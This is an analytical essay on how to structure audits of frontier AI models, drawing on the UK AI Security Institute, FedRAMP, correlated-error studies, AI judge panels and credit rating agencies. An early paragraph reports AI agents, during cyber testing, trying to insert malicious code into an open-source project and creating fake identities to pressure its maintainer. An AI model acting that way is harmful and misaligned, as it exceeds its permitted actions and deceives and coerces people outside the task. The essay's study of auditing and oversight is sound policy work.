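The institute's record as an adviser is easier to document. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models completed half of apprentice-level hacking tasks on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024. On November 29, 2026, the institute wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham that AI companies are using AI to build their next models and that there is evidence this is speeding up development. Burnham read from the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day, according to the transcript its chair published (Byrne, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). The institute also warned that current safety methods have "significant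 limitations," with no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). Separate auditors, each bound to keep one client's secrets, would have had trouble giving the prime minister such an overview.

Central testers can also cause incidents. *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that during the institute's routine tests in the summer of 2026, agents built by Anthropic and OpenAI tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake online identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it. The institute itself disclosed the incident within days, but a body that tests every developer's most capable agents has to contain all of them.

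The institute's greatest weakness is that it depends on permission, because it has no legal power to make a company share a model. In September 2026 the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their new models from the institute until US agencies had tested them. Kelly wrote that a senior US official defended the request by saying "they're American companies." *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that the White House reversed course in October, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days.

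Seventeen days is a short time for most institutions, but both companies had already launched the models when the news broke. A tester who gets access that late can still find flaws, but can no longer prevent the model's release. In November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in British AI policy. A British law could bind companies that operate in Britain, but it would not stop the US government from asking American companies to refuse access.

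### FedRAMP: "do once, use many times"

Cloud computing offers a longer test of whether many users can rely on one assessment. Before 2011, US government agencies separately checked the security of each cloud service they wanted to use, sometimes with their own readings of the federal rules. The government then created the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) on the principle "do once, use many times," as the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica recounts in a 2026 investigation.

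On FedRAMP's main traditional route, a cloud company hires an accredited outside assessor. An agency that wants the service reviews the results and approves the service for its own use. FedRAMP's staff then review the whole package and, if satisfied, authorize the service. Other agencies can reuse that package instead of starting again, although Microsoft points out that each agency's officials still make the final decision to accept the risk.

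If 20 agencies use a service, one full review can replace 20, and the company prepares its evidence once. The actual savings are hard to establish. In January 2026, FedRAMP (2026) was still proposing that companies report what their assessments cost, to comply with a 2022 law.

The delays are better documented. FedRAMP (2025) reports that the program authorized fewer than 350 services in roughly its first ten years, and that in mid-2024 more than 75 services already approved by agencies were waiting for its review. The General Services Administration, which houses the program, said authorizations took over a year (GSA, 2025). Companies often spent years preparing documents and looking for an agency to sponsor them, according to FedTech's *FedRamp 20x Opens the Door to Fast Access to Secure Services* (2026). The program was meant to spare companies repeated reviews, but it made the first review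 very slow, and a small company without a sponsoring agency might never get one.

The redesign, FedRAMP 20x, began in March 2025. It automates much of the assessment and drops the sponsor requirement. FedRAMP reported a record 144 authorizations in fiscal year 2025, about three times its earlier annual average, and declared the backlog eliminated. Most came through the old route, where FedRAMP had cut the final review to under 30 days (FedRAMP, 2025). In the new route's first two pilots, FedRAMP initially authorized 12 of 26 submissions and 8 of 14, respectively. The second pilot gave places to priority AI services (FedRAMP, 2026). FedRAMP opened the new route to companies generally in June 2026 (*Propelling Change*, 2026).

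The backlog may have moved from final review to the earlier step of finding a sponsor. Clearing the review queue does not help companies that never found a sponsor to get them into it. In 2026 FedRAMP proposed a temporary sponsor-free version of the old route to deal with some of the authorization backlog, according to Mondaq's *FedRAMP Issues Final Proposed Changes to Cloud Authorization Process* (2026).

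FedRAMP's output also rose while the program shrank to about two dozen employees and a budget of $10 million, its lowest in a decade. Automation or weaker scrutiny could explain that. Former staff told ProPublica that the program is now little more than a rubber stamp. The General Services Administration replied that FedRAMP has stronger oversight than before, but that its role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough." On that view, FedRAMP makes sure that agencies have enough information to decide for themselves. Many agencies lack the staff to do so, which was one reason to pool the reviews.

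### The product that was too widely used to reject

ProPublica's main example is GCC High, a Microsoft cloud suite for sensitive government data. The Justice Department approved it in early 2020, and FedRAMP's review began that April. The reviewers asked for diagrams showing where Microsoft encrypts data as it moves between servers. After 480 hours of review and 18 technical sessions, the reviewers still did not have the diagrams, and FedRAMP ended the process in October 2023.

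Microsoft objected, and the Justice Department, which already relied on the product, supported it. A new FedRAMP director restarted the review in 2024. His team finished reviewing only two of the suite's many services and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture." FedRAMP authorized GCC High anyway on December 26, 2024, with conditions and a warning to agencies about unknown risks. The team reasoned that a refusal would affect the agencies already using it. Microsoft maintains that it provided comprehensive documentation and that FedRAMP had no clear standard for the diagrams.

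Even if Microsoft is right about the diagrams, the reviewers authorized a system they said they could not properly assess. Agencies could use GCC High during the review, so every month of delay made it harder to refuse authorization. The Justice Department's approval also signaled to other agencies that the product met federal standards, and they reused that judgment even though FedRAMP's own staff did not trust it.

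The same thing could happen with AI. If Calder's model were already running in 20 agencies when a shared examiner found a serious flaw, the examiner would be under similar pressure to approve the model with a warning. A small public team would again face a much larger company that controls the evidence.

The comparison is weaker in other respects. FedRAMP assesses services against established federal security requirements, whereas experts still disagree about how to test AI for many dangers. FedRAMP's queue came from hundreds of services, while frontier AI has only a few developers, so a well-staffed examiner might keep up. A review that takes a year or more would be useless for a model that its developer replaces within months.

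One advantage FedRAMP has over UK AISI is that companies need its approval to sell cloud services across the government, which gives them a reason to cooperate, at least until their product is in wide use. UK AISI tries to test models before release, when rejecting one would do the least damage, but it has no power to block a release.

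## When do several auditors catch more than one?

Suppose Calder's new model can help someone make a chemical weapon, and each auditor has a 20% chance of missing this. If three auditors work independently and each has a veto, the model passes only if all three miss the danger, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or less than 1%. Ten such auditors would all miss it about once in ten million audits.

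This calculation relies on two unsafe assumptions: that the auditors' mistakes are independent, and that Calder has to accept every report.

### What a shared cause does to the arithmetic

Engineers who design backup systems often use the *beta-factor model*. It attributes a share β of each component's failures to a cause that disables all the components together, and treats the rest as random, as ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* explains. Typical shared causes include vibration, contamination and miscalibration. If each auditor misses a danger with probability $m$, the chance that all $n$ auditors miss it is

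$$\beta m + (1-\beta m)\left(\frac{(1-\beta)m}{1-\beta m}\right)^n$$

Suppose half of each auditor's misses have a shared cause, such as a flawed chemistry test. Then the test makes all three auditors miss the danger 10% of the time. In the other 90% of cases, each auditor has an 11% chance of missing it for its own reasons, and all three rarely do so together. The overall chance that all three miss it is about 10.1%, nearly 13 times the figure for independent auditors. Hiring a fourth or a tenth auditor would barely help, because the chance cannot fall below 10%. Repairing the test so that it causes misses only 5% of the time would cut the overall chance to about 5.1%.

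Calder may also be free to choose which report to publish. If one favorable report is enough, the dangerous model passes unless all three auditors catch it, and the chance of a false pass rises to 1 − 0.8³ = 0.488. Adding auditors under that rule raises the chance further, because each one might mistakenly approve the model.

The table compares these rules with a majority vote. The last column assumes that each auditor wrongly fails a safe model 5% of the time, independently of the others.

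| Rule for release | Dangerous model passes (independent misses) | Dangerous model passes (half of misses shared) | Safe model blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three auditors approve | 0.008 | 0.101 | 0.143 |
| At least two approve | 0.104 | 0.131 | 0.007 |
| At least one approves | 0.488 | 0.368 | 0.0001 |

A veto by any one auditor is far safer than a majority vote if the auditors err independently. Most of that advantage disappears when their errors share a cause, but the veto still blocks one safe model in seven. A regulator who relies on vetoes therefore needs to know how much the auditors have in common.

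### How many auditors should one budget buy?

So far we have assumed that extra auditors cost nothing. The following model uses invented numbers, only to illustrate what happens when the auditors have to share a budget.

A regulator divides a budget $B$ equally among $n$ auditors. Each spends a fixed amount $F$ learning how Calder's systems work and uses the rest to look for dangers. An honest auditor misses a danger with probability $e^{-k(B/n-F)}$, so more money helps, but each extra dollar helps less than the one before. Each auditor also has an independent chance $c$ of capture, and a captured auditor approves everything. If every auditor has a veto, the chance that all of them miss the danger is

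$$\left[c+(1-c)e^{-k(B/n-F)}\right]^n$$

Let the budget be $4 million, the fixed cost $500,000 and $k=1$, so each additional million dollars of searching cuts an auditor's chance of missing the danger by 63%.

| Auditors | No capture | 10% chance of capture, independent | 10% chance that all are captured together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.030 | 0.127 | 0.127 |
| 2 | 0.050 | 0.090 | 0.145 |
| 3 | 0.082 | 0.118 | 0.174 |
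| 4 | 0.135 | 0.174 | 0.222 |

Without capture, one auditor is best. Dividing the search among several honest auditors does no harm in this model, but each additional auditor spends another $500,000 learning the same systems.

With a 10% chance of capture, the best number of auditors becomes two. A captured auditor working alone wastes the whole budget, but if only one of two is captured, the honest one would still find the danger 78% of the time with half the money. Two auditors do better than one once the chance of capture exceeds about 3%, while three do better than two only once it exceeds about 44%. The best number also depends on the budget. With $8 million, four auditors would do best and would jointly miss the danger only 0.8% of the time, though three would do almost as well.

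The last column shows what happens if one payer can capture all the auditors together. Two auditors then do worse than one, because the second adds overhead but no protection.

The model also applies to shared tests. If a free common test cut each auditor's fixed cost to $100,000, three auditors would all miss the danger 4.8% of the time, compared with 9.0% for two auditors who build their own tests. But the saving isn't worth it if the common test has more than about a 4.5% chance of being unable to detect the danger.

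The model leaves out false alarms and delay, which both grow with the number of vetoes. It also leaves out specialization, though a virologist and a security expert may find more together than two generalists with the same budget. Finally, it assumes that honest auditors make their mistakes independently, and this assumption has the most evidence against it.

### Twenty-seven programs with the same mistakes

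In 1969 Martin Landau, a scholar of public administration, made the classic case for letting government bodies duplicate each other's work. He began with an airliner that landed safely despite a faulty rudder because other features of the plane could compensate, and argued that organizations could be redundant in the same way. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022) quotes his claim, based on work by the mathematician John von Neumann, that it takes "only arithmetic increases in redundancy to yield geometric increases in reliability."

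Landau also argued that an organization with the absolute minimum number of parts could not detect its own errors. Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021) quotes this passage and gives rocket launches as a modern example. The Pentagon was paying an average of more than $400 million per launch and had no way to know that this was too much until SpaceX offered launches for under $100 million.

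In the rocket example, the two suppliers only have to differ enough for someone to notice. The geometric improvement in reliability requires each new unit to fail independently of the others, which is a much stronger condition.

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether versions of a program written by different people fail independently. In multi-version programming, several people write the same program separately, and a computer takes a majority vote of the results. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a small anti-missile program from one specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each version had to pass 200 test cases. The researchers then ran all 27 on another million.

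Six of the programs never failed, and the average version failed on about 7 inputs in 10,000. Two or more versions failed on the same input 1,255 times. If the versions had failed independently, this would have happened about 126 times, judging from the paper's test statistic. On two inputs, eight versions failed together.

About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works with unlimited precision but not on a real computer. More than one programmer overlooked a way for three points to lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson blamed these two faults on gaps in the programmers' knowledge of mathematics, since the specification was clear. Students at different universities made the same mistakes, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several of them.

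Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of the method, and his former students objected that a more disciplined development process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, that the critics' own studies had not tested for independence. A later NASA-led group, which included one of the critics, ran 20 programs on 921,000 inputs and again found that failures were not independent.

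The reply's most important result for auditors is that redundancy made failure about 17 times rarer. A single version failed at an average rate of 0.0007, and three versions voting together failed at 0.00004. That is a large improvement, though most of the theoretical benefit never appeared. If the versions had failed independently at the same individual rates, the three together would have failed around one time in a million, by a rough calculation.

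Auditors who work from one standard are much like students who wrote programs from one specification. Their tests may look different and still fail on the same case. Knight and Leveson found that many faults that caused simultaneous failures seemed unrelated, and sometimes lay in different parts of the programs. The comparison is limited because a program produces one output from one input, whereas an auditor can follow a suspicion, interview an engineer or ask a second auditor about an odd result. The experiment also studied only honest error, so it provides no evidence about capture.

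Such an experiment would be hard to repeat for the worst dangers. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that when failures must be extremely rare, experiments cannot justify assuming they are independent. Knight and Leveson needed a million tests to see how often good programs failed together. A regulator who wants to know whether two auditors would both miss a model capable of starting a pandemic will not have nearly that many test cases.

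### How an extra guard can weaken security

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards could make the sites less secure. A new guard might secretly be working with the attackers. Guards might also shirk because they expect their colleagues to do the work, and managers who feel well protected might take bigger risks.

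All of these could happen in AI auditing. If several auditors need access to a model's weights, more people could steal or leak them. An auditor who knows that two others are checking the same filter may check it less carefully. And Calder might release a more dangerous model because three auditors have approved its safeguards.

How much shirking matters depends on how much less effective each person becomes as others are added. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) examines Sagan's example of shirking, in which a lone guard is 75% effective and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. The force as a whole peaks at 84% with two guards and becomes useless with six.

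Bunn changed one assumption, so that each new guard reduces everyone's effectiveness by 15% of its current level. The force's effectiveness now peaks at about 92% with five guards, then declines slowly. With a 5% reduction, it rises to almost 100% and stays there well past 15 guards. Bunn thought these gentler versions more plausible because many facilities have large guard forces, and their managers apparently don't think the guards have become useless.

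Having more colleagues can even make each person more effective. Some guards at nuclear plants said they would probably run from an attack because they expected to lose, and Bunn suggests they would be more likely to fight if they had enough colleagues. A larger force can also require two people for any critical task, which makes a single traitor less dangerous. An auditor might likewise find it easier to criticize a powerful client if a second auditor had seen the same evidence.

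Neither Sagan nor Bunn had data on how large these effects are. Bunn recommended collecting some from the mock attacks that nuclear facilities already have to undergo. AI regulators could similarly plant known flaws in a model and record which auditors find them, alone and in groups. They would have to keep auditors from knowing which model had the flaws, since people are less likely to shirk when they know they are being tested.

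### When everyone consults the same algorithm

Auditors can be independent as organizations and still rely on the same AI. Economists and computer scientists call this *algorithmic monoculture*, by analogy with a region that grows a single crop. The usual worry is that one shock could make everyone who relies on the same system fail at once, but Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that a monoculture can also do harm without one.

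In one model, firms compete to hire from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own imperfect judgment or use a common algorithm that is more accurate. Any one firm does better with the algorithm, but if all of them adopt it, they can end up with worse employees overall. This is because the second firm to choose takes the next name from the same list, which has the same mistakes. If the firms ranked candidates separately, the second firm's choice would use new information.

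The size of this loss depends on the market. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets an upper limit on it in one model of hiring, and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. Firms that miss the best candidate usually hire a decent one, and the candidate may find work elsewhere. Nothing comparable makes up for the loss when all auditors miss the same dangerous ability, so the result is only mildly reassuring about auditing.

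Language models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and of 71 models on another set of 14,042. When two models in the larger group were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. In the smaller group, the figures were 60% and 33%.

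Models from the same company were more alike. More accurate models also shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Kim and colleagues simulated hiring by 20 firms, each of which picked a language model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with the 0.3% expected if the firms had ranked applicants at random.

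Comparing models two at a time can understate how often they all fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models from 21 providers a set of competition mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 5.2% of the problems, but a standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs predicted only 2.3%. Chen attributes the excess to something that affects the whole group at once, as the common cause does in the beta-factor model.

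The 5.2% comes from 17 problems out of 330, so the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 8%. Because a program graded the answers, some of the 17 may also reflect a wrong answer key or a formatting quirk. Those errors would also be common-cause failures, but in the test rather than the models.

### Nine AI judges, two votes

Many evaluators use an *AI judge*, a language model that grades the answers of other models, because no team could read hundreds of thousands of transcripts. Some combine several judges and trust the result when the judges agree. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much evidence that agreement provides.

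Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer for each pair was the majority view of 100 people. If $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges, a panel of $n$ judges contains roughly as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}$$

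independent judges. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2. Even an endless supply of similar judges would be worth only about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, where independent judges would have been expected to fail together on fewer than one. When the nine agreed unanimously, they were right 91% of the time, compared with a theoretical 99.99%. The panel's overall accuracy was 72.0%, and its best single member scored 71.8%.

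Human annotators did much better on the same measure of independence, with an effective number of 5.8. The comparison slightly overstates their advantage, because their majority answer also counted as the right one.

Those judges are old by the standards of late 2026, but stronger models seem to be more alike. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers, where the judge had to pick the better one. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have, and together they were worth about 1.4 independent judges. Differences in question difficulty don't seem to explain much of the correlation among these frontier judges, since adjusting for difficulty, as measured by weaker models' errors, hardly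 changed it on this test.

Frontier models shared few errors with weaker, small open-weight models, so adding five open-weight judges to six frontier ones raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8. But more independence did not always improve decisions. The mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, while GPT, Claude and Grok on their own reached 93.3%. On a second dataset, where the frontier models were much less accurate, the mixed panel did best.

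Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why variety can disappoint. If two auditors miss a danger with probabilities $m_1$ and $m_2$, and their errors have a correlation $\rho$, the chance that both miss it is

$$m_1m_2+\rho\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)m_2(1-m_2)}$$

If two auditors each miss 20% of dangers and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both will miss the same 12% of dangers. Halving the correlation lowers that to 8%. Halving each auditor's miss rate, with the correlation unchanged, lowers it to 5.5%. In this example, improving each auditor helps more than making their misses less correlated.

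Experiments with real models support the same conclusion. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open-weight models judge whether fixed claims were true, partly by reading signals inside the models. With one method of reading them, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose slightly.

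### Auditors who share models and benchmarks

If three auditors use the same AI judge on the same benchmark, their three reports contain little more evidence than one. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 among repeated votes by one Qwen model on a standard test of judges. By the formula above, six votes with a correlation of 0.95 are worth 1.04 independent votes. Human reviewers who check the AI's work would add some independence, unless they look only at the cases it flags.

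Using AI judges from different model families helps, but the same study found that when all the judges had the same prompt, these mixed panels still fell short of what independent voters would achieve. If a shared benchmark leaves out a question, no choice of judges can make up for the omission.

The judge may also resemble the model it is grading. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), nine AI judges graded written answers from dozens of models without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A large Qwen model marked 71% of a much smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test. Using a judge from another company therefore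 only partly solves the problem.

These experiments mostly involve short questions with known answers. An audit of Calder would also include documents, interviews and logs, and human experts would make the important decisions, so the effective numbers do not apply to it directly. They are most relevant to the automated part of an audit, which is likely to grow as models produce more output than people can read.

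Some shared errors are easy to catch, even without knowing the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of claims in which exactly one could be true, such as "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and its opposite. If two judges accept both claims, they must share an error. The method cannot catch judges who consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one. *JuryProbe* (2026) proposes rechecking the riskiest approvals from a panel of AI judges against source evidence. For Calder, the equivalent would be having chemists examine some of the answers that every judge considered harmless.

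Auditors can also look for different kinds of evidence. One might test the finished model for knowledge of chemical weapons while another searches the training data for the relevant papers. A mistake in the test would not affect the search. The same reasoning applies to safeguards. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares seven alignment techniques on seven ways they can fail, because several layers of protection add little if they all fail under the same conditions. A regulator that can afford two audits of Calder could require the second auditor to use a separately built test, a different AI judge and at least one source of evidence the first did not use. This would raise the fixed cost $F$, so the budget might cover fewer auditors.

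## What do credit ratings show about having few raters, or more?

A *credit rating* is a grade for how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. A rating agency, like an AI auditor, may see a company's private information, and others rely on its judgment without repeating the work. A few agencies have dominated the business for decades, and researchers can check old ratings against whether the borrowers repaid.

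The two largest agencies are Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Moody's, followed by Fitch. S&P's grades run from AAA, the safest, to D, for debt already in default. Each step is called a notch. Bonds rated BBB− or better are *investment grade*. The notch just below that matters most to borrowers because many pension funds and insurers are not allowed to buy bonds below investment grade.

### How three agencies became hard to avoid

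People used ratings long before any law required them. John Moody published the first corporate ratings in 1909, in a book that graded railroad bonds. *The Value of Ratings* (Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt, 2023) found that when Moody graded a bond lower than its price implied, investors demanded a higher yield, even though public information largely explained his grades.

In 1936, federal bank regulators barred banks from holding bonds rated below investment grade in recognized rating manuals. In 1975, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, began using ratings to enforce its net capital rule, which makes securities firms hold enough money to absorb losses. According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), SEC staff decided that the ratings that counted would be those of S&P, Moody's and Fitch, which they called "nationally recognized statistical rating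 organizations," or NRSROs. The SEC added four more agencies by 2000, but never defined the term or explained how an agency could qualify.

Other rules came to depend on ratings, including those that set how much capital banks and insurers must hold. A company that wanted to sell bonds widely therefore needed a rating from a nationally recognized agency, whether or not investors learned anything from it. A new agency had trouble winning clients without that recognition, which was hard to get without already having clients.

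### When borrowers began to pay

The agencies originally sold their ratings to investors, but in the early 1970s they began to charge the issuer, the company whose bonds they rate. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) cites the spread of cheap photocopying at that time as one explanation, since an agency cannot easily sell a rating that its customers can copy for their friends. Under this issuer-pays model, investors read the ratings for free. In 2008 S&P charged most companies up to 0.0425% of the bond's value, or about $212,000 for a $500 million bond.

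Moody's switched to charging bond issuers for ratings in 1970, and S&P did so in July 1974. The gap let researchers test the effect of the change. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. Once S&P also charged issuers, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared.

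The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that it lowered a bond's yield by roughly a tenth of a percentage point and saved the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars.

Because Moody's rating is the benchmark, the comparison shows that S&P became more generous relative to Moody's, but not which agency was more accurate. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better grade, which is hard to explain as a correction for general strictness before 1974. The effect was also small, so the ratings still had value despite the bias that payment introduced.

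### Thirty AAA securities a day

The worst failure of credit ratings involved home loans. A mortgage-backed security pays investors from a pool of thousands of mortgages. Its issuer divides it into slices, or *tranches*, and the lowest tranches absorb the first losses. The top tranche can deserve an AAA rating even if many of the loans are risky, as long as too many don't default together. Before 2008, banks also bundled lower tranches from many securities into *collateralized debt obligations* (CDOs), divided those into tranches, and obtained AAA ratings for much of the result.

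These ratings depended on a forecast of how many loans would fail at the same time. The agencies' models gave too little weight to the possibility of a nationwide fall in house prices, which could hurt all the loans at once. Because all three agencies made a similar mistake, a second or third rating gave investors little protection. Six auditors using the same flawed test would likewise give little protection against Calder.

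The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created, reported in 2011 that Moody's had given AAA ratings to 30 mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006. Later, 83% of the mortgage securities it rated AAA that year were downgraded. The commission called the credit rating agencies' failures "essential cogs in the wheel of financial destruction."

The models were part of the problem, but the expert judgment meant to catch what they missed also seems to have made one top agency's CDO ratings worse. In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (2012), John Griffin and Dragon Yongjun Tang compared the AAA tranches the agency approved for 916 CDOs with the results of its main model. The agency often approved larger tranches than the model implied. The obvious reasons for an adjustment explained little of the difference, but CDOs with the smallest AAA tranches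 under the model tended to get the biggest increases. CDOs with bigger increases also suffered worse downgrades later.

The agencies had strong reasons to give high ratings. In the first quarter of 2007, rating complex financial products brought in 53% of Moody's revenue, according to press reporting cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Credit Rating Agencies*. The agencies also faced little pressure to rate accurately. Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* quotes the remark that "ratings quality has surprisingly few friends." Issuers wanted high ratings, investors who already held the securities did not want downgrades, and bankers tried to game the agencies' methods.

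### What happens when the client picks the rating

Would more agencies have helped? Two theories from around the time of the crash suggest that they could have made things worse.

Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp (2009) assume that every agency is honest. Agencies make mistakes in both directions, so their ratings are right on average. But the issuer can see several ratings before publishing one, and it publishes the highest. The published ratings are therefore too high on average, even though no agency has inflated its ratings.

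For example, suppose a bond deserves a grade one notch below investment grade. Each agency's error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ notches, and the agencies err independently. If the issuer consults $n$ agencies, the chance that at least one puts the bond above the line is

$$1-\Phi(1/\sigma)^n$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the chance that a standard bell-curve variable falls below $x$. The table uses invented errors of half a notch for a simple bond and one notch for a complex one.

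| Agencies consulted | Simple bond: average inflation | Simple bond: wrongly gets investment grade | Complex bond: average inflation | Complex bond: wrongly gets investment grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.3% | 0 | 15.9% |
| 2 | 0.28 notches | 4.5% | 0.56 notches | 29.2% |
| 3 | 0.42 notches | 6.7% | 0.85 notches | 40.4% |
| 5 | 0.58 notches | 10.9% | 1.16 notches | 57.8% |

Honest agencies disagree more about complex products, so an issuer gains more by shopping around for a high rating. Mortgage securities and CDOs became more complex in the years before the crash. The theory assumes that some investors take a published rating at face value, because investors who knew that an issuer had consulted five agencies could discount the rating it chose.

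The same three agencies would protect investors well if the issuer had to publish every rating. If investors then used the average, the complex bond would appear to be investment grade only 4.2% of the time, compared with 40.4% when the issuer chooses which ratings to publish.

In a model by Patrick Bolton, Xavier Freixas and Joel Shapiro (2012), agencies can also lie. An agency privately learns whether an investment is good or bad, decides what to report, and gets paid only if the issuer buys the report. Inflating a rating earns the agency a fee now, but it may lose future business if a default later exposes the lie. Agencies are more tempted to inflate ratings when more investors trust them without checking.

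If there is only one agency, an issuer that dislikes its rating can't seek another. A second agency lets the issuer drop the bad rating and publish the good one, or use two inflated ratings to persuade trusting investors to pay more. So in this model one agency can serve investors better than two, although it can also charge more.

But an issuer can't always shop for a better rating. S&P and Moody's have a policy of rating essentially all taxable corporate bonds sold publicly in the United States, whether or not the company pays. They can do this because public companies must disclose so much about their finances. But Becker and Milbourn point out that an issuer of a mortgage security can avoid an unwanted rating by withholding information about the loans.

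In this respect, a thorough AI audit is more like a mortgage-security rating than a corporate bond rating. Anyone can test Calder's public model and publish the results without permission. But an auditor who needs the internal logs, or a version of the model without safeguards, can get them only from Calder. If Calder can also decide whether the report is published, it can shop for a favorable one in a way that an ordinary company selling bonds cannot.

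### Did Fitch make its rivals worse?

In the typical industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Its share grew much faster in some industries than in others, so Becker and Milbourn could test the effect of competition by checking whether S&P's and Moody's ratings changed most where Fitch's share grew most.

Their ratings got worse in three ways. They rose toward AAA, explained less of the difference in bond yields, and became worse at predicting default. Default prediction is the most direct test, and Becker and Milbourn ran it on S&P's ratings. In one version of the analysis, where Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P rated below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated investment grade, but only 2.2 times as likely where Fitch's share was high.

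Becker and Milbourn doubt that shopping was responsible, since companies could not escape the two big agencies. They suspect that competition made a good reputation less valuable. An agency that inflates a rating gains a fee $g$ today. If there is a chance $q$ of exposure, and exposure would cost it a yearly profit of $R$ from then on, honesty pays when

$$q\,\frac{\delta R}{1-\delta} > g$$

where $\delta$ is the value today of a dollar received next year. Suppose $R$ is $10 million, $\delta$ is 0.9 and $q$ is 10%. The agency expects to lose $9 million by cheating, so it would turn down a gain of $5 million. If a new rival cuts its yearly profit in half, the expected loss falls to $4.5 million, and cheating pays.

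Something else might have caused both Fitch's growth and the decline in rating quality. Difficulty in predicting defaults seems an unlikely cause, because accounting ratios predicted default no worse in the industries where Fitch grew fastest. Fitch's growth also had no clear link with industry profits or demand for debt. As another check, Becker and Milbourn predicted Fitch's later growth in each industry from its 1995 share alone, which later events could not have affected.

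Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, reexamined the same market and argued that industry characteristics missing from the data could affect both Fitch's share and the ratings. After controlling for these effects, they found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings. This is a serious objection to the claim that competition inflated ratings, but neither team found that a third agency made the first two more accurate.

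Adding an agency can also loosen a standard even if no existing rating changes. Until July 2005, an important Lehman Brothers bond index used the lower of a bond's S&P and Moody's ratings. It then added Fitch and used the middle of the three. For the complex bond in the example above, this change would raise the chance of wrongly counting as investment grade from 2.5% to 6.8%. It would also make one mistakenly harsh rating much less likely to keep out a good bond. This is like replacing a veto for every AI auditor with a majority vote.

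### Entrants with a reason to be strict

Raymond McDaniel of Moody's told the SEC in 2002 that new agencies had historically attracted issuers by offering higher ratings. Moody's had an interest in discouraging new rivals. The market for insurers' ratings is also a counterexample to his claim.

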